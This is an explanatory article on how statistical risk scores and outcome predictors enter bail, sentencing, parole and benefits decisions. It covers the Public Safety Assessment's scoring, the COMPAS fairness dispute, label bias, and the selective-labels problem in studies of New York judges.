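# Using AI predictions of legal outcomes in court and agency decisions

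## Where predictions enter bail, sentencing, benefits and court decisions

Legal prediction uses statistical models to estimate a legal outcome, which is an event that a legal institution produces or records, such as an arrest, a missed court date, a denied benefit or a judgment. Judges, parole boards and benefits officials read estimates about a case while deciding it. A *risk assessment* scores how likely a person is to miss court or to face a new arrest or conviction. An *outcome predictor* forecasts how a court or agency will decide a case. Risk assessments are routine in American criminal justice, while outcome predictors for a judge's own use remain mostly a proposal. The *score* is the number either kind of model gives for one person or case, and a *recommendation* is an action that somebody has chosen to attach to that number.

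### The decisions at issue

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the accused person waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, this decision requires a forecast. In federal cases, the U.S. Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024) requires the judge to release the person on a promise to return, or on a bond that requires no money up front, unless that would fail to secure the person's appearance or would endanger somebody. In that case, the judge must choose the least restrictive conditions that would be enough. The judge can order detention only after holding a hearing and finding that no conditions would be enough. The judge weighs the charge, the strength of the evidence, the danger that release would pose, and the person's history and ties, including any record of missed court dates.

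State courts decide the same question less formally, and a risk score carries obvious weight when the judge has little other information. *Triage Score*, by Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), describes four Utah counties where the judge made the first decision from a file, without a hearing or argument from either side. The file held the charges, a paragraph or two sworn by the arresting officer, any criminal history the judge chose to look up and, in some cases, a risk score. In Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, a court employee summarized the case by telephone and the judge decided within minutes, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by the economist Albright (2025).

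A federal judge must choose a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for the purposes listed in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*: just punishment, deterrence, protection of the public from further crimes by the defendant, and training or treatment. The judge must also state reasons in open court. A forecast of reoffending is directly relevant to protecting the public, but not to how much punishment the crime deserves.

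Judges usually see the prediction in the presentence report, as in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Supreme Court of Wisconsin, 2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His report included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending and of violent reoffending, each from one to ten. All three of his scores were high. The report also included a warning that the scores should not be used to set the severity of a sentence or to choose between prison and probation. The prosecutor relied on them anyway, and the trial judge cited them among his reasons for ruling out probation. The state supreme court upheld the sentence, reasoning that other factors independently supported it and the scores had not been decisive.

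The law can require parole boards to use predictions when they decide whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence outside prison. New York Executive Law requires the state's parole board to adopt written procedures that use risk and needs principles to measure, among other things, a prisoner's likelihood of success on release. In *Garfield v. Evans*, a New York court ordered a new hearing for a prisoner because the board had not used COMPAS at his hearing in October 2011. In Wisconsin, by contrast, a sentencing judge may consult COMPAS but must not let it settle the sentence.

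Eligibility for public benefits is a different sort of question because it mostly concerns the present. An official, not a judge, usually decides first, applying conditions set by the legislature. For Social Security disability benefits in the United States, an examiner at a state agency decides whether a medical condition prevents the claimant from doing substantial work and will last at least a year or end in death. An administrative law judge can hear a later appeal. Agencies tend to use predictive models for related decisions, such as which claims to expedite or investigate for fraud. Scores can also set the order of a queue. Albright gives the example of housing for homeless people in the United States, where a vulnerability assessment helps to rank applicants and officials allocate a fixed supply of homes in that order, so one applicant's higher score can move another down the list.

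The last kind of decision is the ruling on a claim, such as whether a tenant owes rent or an employer broke a contract. A judge or jury decides on the evidence and the applicable law. Earlier rulings matter as precedents, for their reasoning, and nobody is supposed to find for a landlord because landlords win most such cases. A forecast of the ruling can help a lawyer weigh a settlement or a court sort its caseload, but its role is less clear if the judge reads it before ruling.

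### One person through the Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a good tool to learn from because its makers publish all of its arithmetic. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures paid for its development. *About the Public Safety Assessment*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports the tool's users, says the PSA was developed from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah adopted it statewide, and many cities and counties also use it.

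The Public Safety Assessment has nine inputs, which Imai and colleagues describe as age plus eight criminal-history factors, although one of the eight is whether the current charge is violent. The answers earn points toward three separate totals, one for missing court, one for any new arrest and one for a new violent arrest. The table lists the points from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) beside the answers for a fictitious defendant in a sample report to a judge, the Montana Court Administrator's Office's *Montana Pretrial Public Safety Assessment* (2026). The defendant is 41 and faces charges of trespass and a first theft.

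| Input | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest | Sample defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | – | 41 |
| Current charge violent | – | – | 2, plus 1 if 20 or younger | No |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 | No |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 for a conviction of either kind | 1 | 1 for a conviction of either kind | Yes |
| Prior felony conviction | (counted above) | 1 | (counted above) | No |
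| Prior violent conviction | – | 1, or 2 for three or more | 1, or 2 for three or more | None |
| Missed court in past two years | 2, or 4 for two or more | 1, or 2 for two or more | – | None |
| Missed court before that | 1 | – | – | No |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – | Yes |
| **Sample total** | **1** | **3** | **1** | |

Fixed rules then convert the totals. One point for missed court becomes a score of 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and three points for new arrest become a 3 on a second scale from 1 to 6. The violence total produces only a flag, which applies once the total reaches four points, so this defendant has none. The sums are easy enough to do on paper, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) forbids hand scoring, to avoid mistakes, and forbids combining the three results into one.

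The advice comes from a separate local document, which some places call a release conditions matrix and others a decision-making framework. As Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains, a committee of judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, police and others draws a grid with one scale along each side and writes a level of supervision in each box. Committees elsewhere have assigned different levels to this defendant's scores. Tuolumne County, California (2024) assigns Release Level 2, while Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix* assigns Release Level 1.

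| Same scores (2 and 3) | Likely to appear | Likely arrest-free | Presumed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana Court Administrator's Office | 90% | 75% | Monitoring level 1, passive |
| Tuolumne County | 85% | 78% | Release Level 2 |
| Boone County Adult Court Services | 89% | 87% | Release Level 1 |

The percentages differ as well as the levels. A place that has just adopted the PSA does not know how often its own residents with a given score will succeed, so the *Guide* suggests starting with figures from the places where researchers developed the tool.

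Local rules matter because a defendant facing a serious charge can still score low. A 30-year-old with no record who is charged with murder gets zero points for missed court, zero for new arrest and two for violence, which gives the lowest score on both scales and no violence flag. A 19-year-old with the same charge and no record scores 1 for missed court and 2 for new arrest, and still gets no flag. The *Guide* acknowledges this problem, and many committees therefore tell judges to consider a higher level for certain serious charges, whatever the scores. When a defendant does get the flag, the City of New Orleans' *Decision-Making Matrix* raises the risk level by one.

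The standard grid has no box for detention because it is meant for people whom the judge has already decided to release. Practice is looser. In Imai and colleagues' Utah trial, the local framework turned the scores into a single recommendation covering release, bail and monitoring.

### From no model to automatic decision

Albright orders the possible arrangements by how far the decision relies on the model. At one end, a person decides without a model, like the Utah judges in the half of the trial that received no PSA. Next, the person sees only a score, as in Loomis's sentencing, where COMPAS gave the judge three bars and no proposed sentence. In the third arrangement, the score comes with a recommendation that the person may override. At the far end, a rule turns the score into the decision without anyone else's input.

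Kentucky moved from the second arrangement to the third without changing its model, a checklist that gave each defendant up to 24 points. Court staff could tell the judge whether the total counted as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law made release without money bail the recommendation for everyone rated low or moderate. Judges could override the recommendation by saying a couple of words, such as "flight risk", to the court employee on the phone.

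In bail, the fully automatic arrangement exists mainly in research, where economists compare judges' decisions with those a rule would have produced. The queue for housing comes closer to being fully automatic in practice. Legal definitions do little to distinguish the arrangements. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in the US Congress, covers any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making", which includes every arrangement except the first.

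### How to judge a prediction

The *label* is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. For the PSA's new-arrest score, the label is an arrest, citation or summons while on pretrial release, which is not the same as a crime.

A *threshold* is the score at which people start treating a case differently. Kentucky's was 14 points. About 90% of cases fell below it, but before the law, judges had granted release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a threshold matching the judges' existing habits would have been 4. The legislature wanted more people out of jail and chose a threshold that would make this clear to judges. Data alone could not settle whether 4 or 14 was the better choice, because that depends on how much jail time is justified to prevent a missed court date.

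Every threshold produces two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a person predicted to fail who does not, such as a defendant rated high-risk who attends every hearing and is not arrested again. A *false negative* is a person predicted to succeed who fails, such as a defendant rated low-risk who is arrested again a month later. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. In Boone County's matrix, people with the worst new-arrest score have a 70% chance of staying arrest-free, so a judge who treated that score as a prediction of arrest would be wrong for 70 of every 100 people. In Tuolumne County, the judge would be wrong for 47 of every 100.

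*AUC* (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks people, without using a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. *Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), cites AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. At 0.70, a tool gives the higher score to the person who had the outcome in about 70 of 100 such pairs. A tool that ranks people well in one place may do worse in another. In South Dakota, Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) rated the PSA fair at predicting new arrests and poor at predicting missed court dates. Both scores worked better for white defendants than for Native American defendants.

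A model is well *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about 10% of the people it gives a 10% chance of arrest get arrested. A model can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. If Montana copied Boone County's figures onto its reports, a judge would read 87% where the Montana figure is 75%, but the ranking would be just as good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration. This is an awkward omission, since the percentage is the part a judge can most readily understand.

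### The tools in use in 2026

The term "artificial intelligence" suggests something more elaborate than a table of points. By November 2026, the Center for Justice Innovation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Justice System* described AI at almost every stage of the justice process, from facial recognition to software that summarizes court documents. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) cover police reports drafted from body-camera audio, general-purpose AI for public defenders, and the classification of prisoners.

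Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most deployed risk assessments use older, classical statistical methods. The PSA's points appear to be the rounded results of a logistic regression, a standard method for relating yes-or-no outcomes to a few factors. COMPAS is harder to classify because its owner discloses little. Albright calls it a black-box machine-learning model, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point to reconstructions that behave like a simple weighted sum. The weighted-sum account has more evidence behind it. The only working example of advanced machine learning that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify was at Pennsylvania's parole board, which used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Such methods are probably rare in part because criminal records contain few variables, and studies disagree on whether newer methods predict any better from them.

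Whether simple or complex, a risk score estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes, as Imai and colleagues stress, and courts give it to a judge who is deciding whether to intervene. The judge in the Montana example might order court reminders, which can raise appearance rates by 30 to 50 percent, according to the *Guide*. Given a worse score, a judge might set bail that the defendant cannot pay, and a person in jail has no chance to skip a hearing or be arrested on the street. The resulting record is then used in the next assessment. If the Montana defendant had missed one hearing in the past two years, the score for missed court would have been 4 instead of 2. An outcome predictor can affect its own result more directly, because the judge who reads the forecast also makes the decision it forecasts. When a prediction helps cause the decision or outcome it predicts, what happens to its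 accuracy and to the person it concerns?

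## What the score predicts

A legal score's accuracy depends on what it predicts, which is easy to mistake. It may predict a person's *conduct*, such as stealing a car, fleeing before trial or meeting the conditions for a benefit. It may predict an *official record*, such as an arrest, a finding of fraud or a bench warrant (a judge's order to arrest somebody who missed court). Or it may predict an *official's decision*, such as a sentence, a denial or a ruling. Judges mostly want to know about conduct, but developers mostly train their tools on records because nobody has a complete list of the crimes people commit.

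The names of the scores often don't make clear which recorded events they predict. In the Utah trial of the PSA, Imai and colleagues use "new criminal activity" to mean an arrest or citation for an offense that can carry jail time. "Failure to appear" means that the court issued a bench warrant because the defendant missed a required date. Both outcomes are unknown for a defendant in jail. In New Mexico, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, counted any new arrest or criminal charge, and they call the share of defendants without one the "public safety rate". Zottola, Desmarais and Chen use the plainer name "new criminal arrest" in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (2025).

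Sentencing tools have the same problem. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies that compared scores with later reoffending. Depending on the study, "reoffending" could mean an arrest, a charge, a conviction or a return to prison.

A record that stands in for conduct is a *proxy label*. Leaving wrongful arrests aside, the two are related like this:

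chance of arrest = chance of an offense × chance that an offense leads to arrest

A judge wants to know the chance of an offense, but a model trained on arrests predicts that chance multiplied by the chance that the offense leads to an arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines police reports of violent incidents with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in the Nashville area. Suppose two people, one in each city, both have a 20% chance of committing a simple assault that the police hear about. Their chances of arrest for it are about 5% in Memphis and 11% in Nashville. A model that predicted arrests accurately would give the Nashville resident about twice the score, even though both people are equally likely to commit such an assault. This distortion is called *label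 bias*, and it occurs when the link between record and conduct varies from one group of people to another.

### Hard cases

A parole board can send somebody back to prison for a technical breach that is not a crime, such as missing an appointment or breaking a curfew. The return also depends on whether a parole officer reported the breach and how the board responded. A model that learns from such cases partly predicts how strict the officers are. One study in Fazel and colleagues' review tested the Ohio Risk Assessment System on 5,482 people on probation and counted a new arrest and a revocation for a technical violation as the same outcome.

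Suppose a benefits agency stops a payment because the claimant did not return a form. The claimant may still meet every condition for the benefit. If a developer labels all stopped payments as "ineligible", the model will learn to pick out people who move often or struggle with official letters. It could predict stopped payments very accurately, since those people will keep losing their benefits, but its predictions would be a poor guide to who is entitled to them.

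An eviction filing is an official record that a landlord has taken a tenant to court. At that point no court has decided anything, and the tenant may owe nothing. A model trained on filings predicts which tenants landlords will take to court, which depends on the landlord as well as on whether the tenant has paid the rent.

*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) puts forecasts of reoffending and of court decisions in one category, predictions about the future, but their labels are quite different. A lawyer who wants to predict how a court will rule needs no proxy, because the court publishes its ruling. The proxy problem returns if somebody uses the forecast as a guide to how the court *should* rule.

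### How accurate the scores are

*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais and others, 2021), a review of 11 studies, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for pretrial tools. For sentencing tools, Fazel and colleagues found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and did not involve the tool's developers. Smaller studies and developers' own studies typically reported higher figures.

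Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 better studies as having a high risk of bias. For ten of them, one reason was that the researchers usually had records from only one state, so they would count a person arrested in another state as not having reoffended. Only two of the 36 studies in the full review reported calibration, both for Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as the records showed.

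Newer results fall in much the same range. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found an AUC of 0.71 for a tool called OxRec. Severson and colleagues tested the PSA on 10,872 felony cases in two New Mexico judicial districts. The AUC was 0.713 for missed court dates, 0.678 for new arrests or charges and 0.584 for the violence flag. The table gives the success rates behind the first two New Mexico figures.

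| PSA score | Appeared in court | No new arrest or charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 83.2% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 72.8% | 79.7% |
| 4 | 63.3% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| 6 | 48.5% | 59.6% |

The scores clearly sort people into groups with different success rates, but as in Boone County, most people with the worst new-arrest score had no new arrest or charge. The violence flag is a weaker predictor. About 13% of flagged defendants had a new violent arrest or charge, compared with 5% of the others, so roughly seven in eight flagged defendants had none.

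Severson and colleagues also checked the official outcome data by looking up cases themselves. The two sources matched in 99% of cases on missed court dates and 92.7% on new arrests or charges. This is good evidence that the database accurately reflects the records, but the check could not detect crimes that nobody recorded.

Arrests also vary in seriousness. Many studies of pretrial rearrest lump petty misdemeanors together with serious felonies, according to *How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026). A developer could count only violent arrests, but *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that those data are more meaningful but scarcer.

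### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. It found a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants and concluded that the tool was biased. Critics replied that unequal error rates do not necessarily show bias. They argued that the proper test was whether a given score meant the same chance of rearrest for both groups, and that COMPAS passed it.

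Researchers soon showed that both sides' findings could be true at once. If two groups have different *base rates* (shares of people with the recorded outcome), an imperfect score cannot have both equal calibration and equal error rates across the groups. In an invented example, each group has 900 people. In both groups, police later arrest 40% of the people with a high score and 10% of those with a low score, so the score is equally well calibrated for both.

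| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 600 people, 240 arrested | 300 people, 120 arrested |
| Low score | 300 people, 30 arrested | 600 people, 60 arrested |
| Base rate | 30% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 360 of 630 (57%) | 180 of 720 (25%) |
| False negative rate | 30 of 270 (11%) | 60 of 180 (33%) |

Group A has more arrests, so a calibrated score has to put more of its members in the high category. In both groups, 60% of the people in that category will be false positives. Group A therefore has more false positives and fewer people who were not arrested, so its false positive rate is higher.

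The general rule follows from counting. Let *p* be the base rate, *v* the share of high scorers whom police arrest, and *m* the false negative rate. Then:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but different *p*, their false positive rates must differ, unless the score never flags anybody wrongly. A court could lower group A's rate by raising the threshold for that group alone, but it would then treat people with the same chance of arrest differently.

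*The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) calls ProPublica's analysis flawed and its conclusions misleading. It adds that studies of other pretrial tools do not consistently find the same pattern, and some find better predictions for people of color. That is a fair warning against generalizing from one county, but the false positive rate still matters, especially to a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble but got a high score.

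### When the label is skewed

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute checked scores against rearrests. Suppose that in the invented example 40% of each group commits an offense, and that police catch 75% of the offenders in group A but only 50% in group B, regardless of their scores. The arrest figures would match the table, but 53% of the high scorers in group A would have committed an offense, compared with 80% in group B. A calibration test based on arrests would not detect that the same score corresponds to different offense rates in the two groups.

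The error rates calculated from arrest records are also wrong. Among people who committed no offense, 52% of group A and 11% of group B have a high score. The figures calculated from arrest records are 57% and 25%, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Adjusting the score to equalize the recorded error rates would not, in general, equalize the real ones.

The direction of the skew depends on the crime. Police find many drug and traffic offenses by looking for them, and Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for these. For violent crime they found the reverse. In about 3.5 million incidents recorded between 2007 and 2016, police in 16 states arrested 56% of white offenders and 42% of Black offenders. Much of the gap was geographic. Memphis police identified 89% of simple-assault offenders as Black, compared with 57% around Nashville,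 and within each area the arrest rates for the two races were similar. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into some crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less.

This weakens the case for treating violent arrests as a clean label. Arrest rates also differ between violent crimes. Across the 16 states, they averaged 73% for murder and 29% for rape, so a tool trained on violent arrests could badly underestimate the risk from sex offenders. These rates cover only incidents that police knew about.

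More data can make the problem worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, simulated crime and arrest and trained a simple model and a complex one to predict arrest. The complex model was always better at predicting arrest, but under some settings the simple model was better at predicting crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* gives neighborhood as an example of the kind of input responsible. Living in a heavily policed area makes arrest more likely, so the input improves predictions of arrest, but it wrongly implies that the resident is more likely to commit a crime.

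Nobody knows the exact size of the bias, but researchers can ask how large it would have to be to change a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) gives a method for this and applies it to COMPAS and to a tool built on Pennsylvania sentencing data.

Desmarais, Monahan and Austin accept that official records contain bias. They argue that judges without a tool rely on the same records, decide in a few minutes and publish no weights. This is a good reason to compare tools with judges rather than with perfection, but it doesn't improve the label. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin also recommend testing scores against filed charges, convictions and people's own reports of offending. Charges and convictions add decisions by prosecutors and courts. Self-reports avoid official decisions, but they require people to admit to crimes.

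### Missed court dates

A common reply is that the failure-to-appear score largely avoids this problem. The court knows who was due and who came, so the police do not have to discover a missed hearing. The near-perfect agreement in New Mexico's records supports this, and the label is probably about as accurate a record of attendance as legal data can provide.

However, people can miss court without fleeing. In *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), the Pretrial Justice Institute objects that the label treats people who face barriers to getting to court like people who run away. This matters to a judge because a reminder or a ride may be enough for people who face barriers but useless for those who run away. Where the label is a bench warrant, as in Utah, it also depends partly on official discretion, because a judge may excuse an absence.

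The cleaner label, missed court dates, has not produced a score that works more evenly across races either. Zottola and colleagues list eight places where researchers tested whether the relationship between PSA scores and outcomes differed by race. It differed in five for missed court dates and in three for new arrests. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research* reports that in Kentucky, Black defendants got lower failure-to-appear scores than white defendants who missed court at the same rate. In Pennington County, Zottola and colleagues recommended that judges stop using the failure-to-appear score to set release conditions, and that the county use it, if at all, to offer voluntary help with getting to court.

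## Outcomes that are never observed

Court records have no outcome for defendants who wait for trial in jail. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which the data contain an outcome only for people who received a particular decision, such as release. *The Selective Labels Problem* points out that the people with known outcomes are not a random sample, because judges picked them. A jailed defendant's arrests after leaving jail cannot replace the missing outcome, since time in jail may change how the person behaves.

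### One hundred identical files

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 60 of them, and police rearrest 12 (20%). She detains the other 40 because of something the record does not show, perhaps a threat she heard in the courtroom. If she had released them, police would have rearrested 20 (50%). A model trained on the released defendants gives everyone with this record a 20% chance of rearrest, so it predicts 20 rearrests if the judge releases all 100, but there would actually be 32.

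Testing the model would not expose the error. A validation study needs outcomes too, so it has to use the same kind of defendants, and it would find that 20% was exactly right. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on selected cases estimates the chance of the outcome given that a human had already judged the case in a certain way. Here, the model estimates the chance of rearrest for someone a judge decided to release, but people use it to answer a broader question.

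The gap also distorts comparisons between models and judges. Suppose a reformer proposes releasing ten of the 40 defendants in jail, chosen at random. The model would predict two more rearrests, but there would actually be five, so the judge was more careful than the model's predictions would imply.

She might instead have detained the 40 for a bad reason, such as scowling. If scowling has nothing to do with crime, police would have rearrested 8 of them had she released them, and the model's total of 20 would be correct. In either case, the records would show 100 identical files, 60 releases and 12 rearrests. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states the general result that selectively labeled data cannot determine a model's average error over the whole population without a further assumption.

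### Refused benefit claims

Similarly, an agency that refuses a claim for benefits rarely learns whether the claim was sound. Suppose an agency receives 100 claims that look identical on paper. It pays 60, and later reviews find 6 of them unsound. It refuses the other 40, and 10 of those claimants appeal and 7 win.

The records show only that between 7 and 37 of the 40 refused claims were sound. The appeals do not show that 70% of them were, since people with strong claims or good advisers are probably more likely to appeal. A developer would estimate 36 by assuming that the refused claims resembled the paid ones, or 7 by treating every refusal that stood as proof of ineligibility.

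An agency could have a second examiner decide a random sample of refusals afresh, since someone can still check whether a claimant met the conditions. Bail courts lack this remedy because nobody can check what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### The New York study

The best-known attempt to deal with missing outcomes in bail is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Ludwig and colleagues. They studied New York City, where 758,027 cases between November 2008 and November 2013 led to a pretrial release decision. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) describe a large part of the same data in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. Judges detained 28% of the defendants in their sample. Of those detained, 79% had missed court before, compared with 41% of those released. The judges clearly considered the file, but it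 was less clear whether they used it well or whether what they saw outside the file helped them.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on the released defendants using gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The outcome they called "crime" was mainly failure to appear in court.

To learn about the people in jail, they used the fact that New York assigns cases more or less at random among judges, some of whom are much more lenient than others. Suppose that in the invented example, a more lenient judge receives another 100 defendants with the same file and releases 80, and police rearrest 20 of them. Because the two groups are alike, her releases are evidence about the kind of person the stricter judge jailed. Based on the strict judge's records alone, releasing everybody could lead to anywhere from 12 to 52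 rearrests. Adding the lenient judge's records narrows the range to 20 to 40, so the model's prediction of 20 is the lowest number still possible.

Differences in leniency also let researchers compare a model with judges using only known outcomes. They start with the defendants whom lenient judges released and simulate jailing those the model rates riskiest until the release rate matches a strict judge's. They then compare how often the remaining defendants missed court with how often those released by the strict judge did. The method cannot cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For them, Kleinberg and colleagues ran the simulation under several assumptions about what the judges might have seen.

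As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount, the strict judges jailed additional defendants from across the range of predicted risk, not just the next-riskiest people. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a policy in which the model chose whom to release. If the detention rate stayed the same, crime fell by up to 24.7%. If the crime rate stayed the same, detention fell by up to 41.9%. These are two ends of one trade-off, so a city could not get both reductions in full. At the rates in Rambachan and Ludwig's sample, the first would cut missed court dates among released defendants from about 15% to 11%, and the second would cut detention from about 28% to 16%. The simulated policy could reduce racial disparities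 at the same time.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' own decisions, with no information about what defendants did afterwards. More surprisingly, following this model would have reduced crime more than the judges did, probably because it keeps the judges' general habits and drops their case-by-case departures from them. If judges had departed from habit because they noticed something useful in the courtroom, dropping those departures should have made the results worse. The results improved instead, so much of what the judges added to the information in the file looks like noise.

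### Mistakes or different goals

That explanation depends on what the judges were trying to do. Suppose a judge releases a single parent with a 40% chance of missing court, because jail would put the children in foster care. She may have predicted the risk perfectly and accepted it, but her decision will count as a mistake in a comparison that measures only missed court dates. Keeping the children out of foster care is what researchers call an *omitted payoff*, a goal that matters to the decision-maker but isn't part of the outcome used to grade the decision. A researcher who cannot see a judge's reasons for mercy cannot distinguish it from noise.

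The objection would be very serious in sentencing, where the judge has to consider how much punishment the crime deserves. It is weaker in bail, because New York law allowed judges to consider only pretrial risk. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that the gains remained if judges cared about defendants' jobs or marriages.

Still, the comparison requires strong assumptions. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan 2021) lists three. Each judge must weigh detention against missed court dates in the same way for every defendant, all judges must weigh them alike, and all judges must have equally good information from outside the file. None of these is very plausible, so Rambachan tested each judge separately and dropped the last two assumptions.

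The test starts from how a judge with accurate beliefs would decide. Let *r* be the chance that a defendant misses court, *m* the cost of a missed date and *j* the cost of jailing somebody who would have appeared. Release has the lower expected cost when *r* × *m* is less than (1 − *r*) × *j*, or equivalently when:

*r* < *j*/(*j* + *m*)

If a missed court date is three times as bad as a needless detention, the cutoff is a 25% chance of missing court. A more lenient judge has a higher cutoff. Whatever a judge's cutoff, everyone she releases should fall below it and everyone she jails should be at or above it, however much she learns in the courtroom.

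Suppose a judge releases defendants with bad records, 40% of whom miss court. She also jails some defendants with clean records, and the outcomes of similar people before more lenient judges show that at most 15% of those she jailed would have missed court. If she jailed everyone above a single risk cutoff, it would have to be above 40% to explain the releases and no higher than 15% to explain the detentions. No cutoff meets both conditions, even if she has information about the defendants that the data lack, so she must be misjudging the risk.

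This conclusion might not hold if her cutoff varied from one defendant to another. Rambachan shows that researchers can justify any set of decisions if every characteristic in the file may change the cutoff, or if the outcomes of jailed defendants could take any value. Testing judges for mistakes therefore always requires an assumption about which characteristics they care about for their own sake. Rambachan and Ludwig tried keeping the cutoff the same for everyone and letting it vary with race, with race and age, or with race and whether the charge was a felony. Allowing for race makes sense because a judge who treats Black defendants more harshly out of prejudice could still be predicting their risk correctly.

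Rambachan and Ludwig tested the 25 busiest judges, who heard 243,118 cases. After a correction for running many tests at once, five judges failed when the cutoff could vary with race and age, and eight failed when it could vary with race and felony charge. Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes comes from the five failures, although the test covered only 25 of the 265 judges in the sample. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted either a missed court date or a rearrest as a bad outcome, at least 64% of the 25 judges failed the test.

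The judges who failed made their mistakes by treating the safest and the riskiest defendants too much alike. For defendants in the middle of the risk range, every judge's decisions were consistent with accurate prediction. For at least three-quarters of the judges who failed before the correction, the largest violation involved Black defendants.

The 20% is a minimum, because a judge can pass the test while making many mistakes, as long as some cutoff and some hidden information could explain them. But a judge can also fail without making any mistakes if she cares about something the test left out. Rambachan and Ludwig give family circumstances as an example. A parent without childcare may be more likely to miss court, but jailing that parent may also do more harm, so a judge who knowingly releases such parents would seem to underestimate their risk. This could account for some of the risky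 releases. It is a weaker explanation for why the same judges jailed people who posed little risk, so some of these judges were probably just predicting badly.

Rambachan's results support a narrower reform than the one Kleinberg and colleagues simulated. Replacing the judges who failed with a statistical rule only for the safest and riskiest defendants was never worse than leaving the decisions to those judges, and it improved outcomes by up to 20%. Outcomes were measured as a weighted combination of missed court dates and detention, under the least favorable assumptions the data allowed. Replacing those judges in every case had mixed effects and could make outcomes up to 25% worse, depending on the weight given to a needless detention.

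The predictions did not need to be exceptionally good to achieve this. Rambachan and Ludwig's model had an AUC of 0.69, about the same as tools already in use. Their data also predate New York's 2019 change to its bail law, so the state's judges may not make the same mistakes under the new rules.

### Ways to fill the gap

Each method of estimating missing outcomes replaces the missing data with an assumption. The table applies several of these methods to the 100 identical files, where the correct answer is 32.

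| Method | Estimated rearrests if all 100 go free |
|---|---|
| Assume nothing | 12 to 52 |
| Assume the jailed are exactly as risky as the released | 20 |
| Assume they are one to two times as risky | 20 to 28 |
| Assume they are one to three times as risky | 20 to 36 |
| Use the lenient judge's records | 20 to 40 |
| Extend the trend across the two judges | 28 or 30 |

The simplest method assumes that jailed defendants would have had the same outcome rate as released defendants with the same file or score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a study of sentencing in Virginia used this method and acknowledged its limitation. The assumption is correct if the file contains everything that influenced the decision. That is most believable when judges decide from written documents, as in Utah, though even there the arresting officer's sworn account may contain details that are not given to the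 model.

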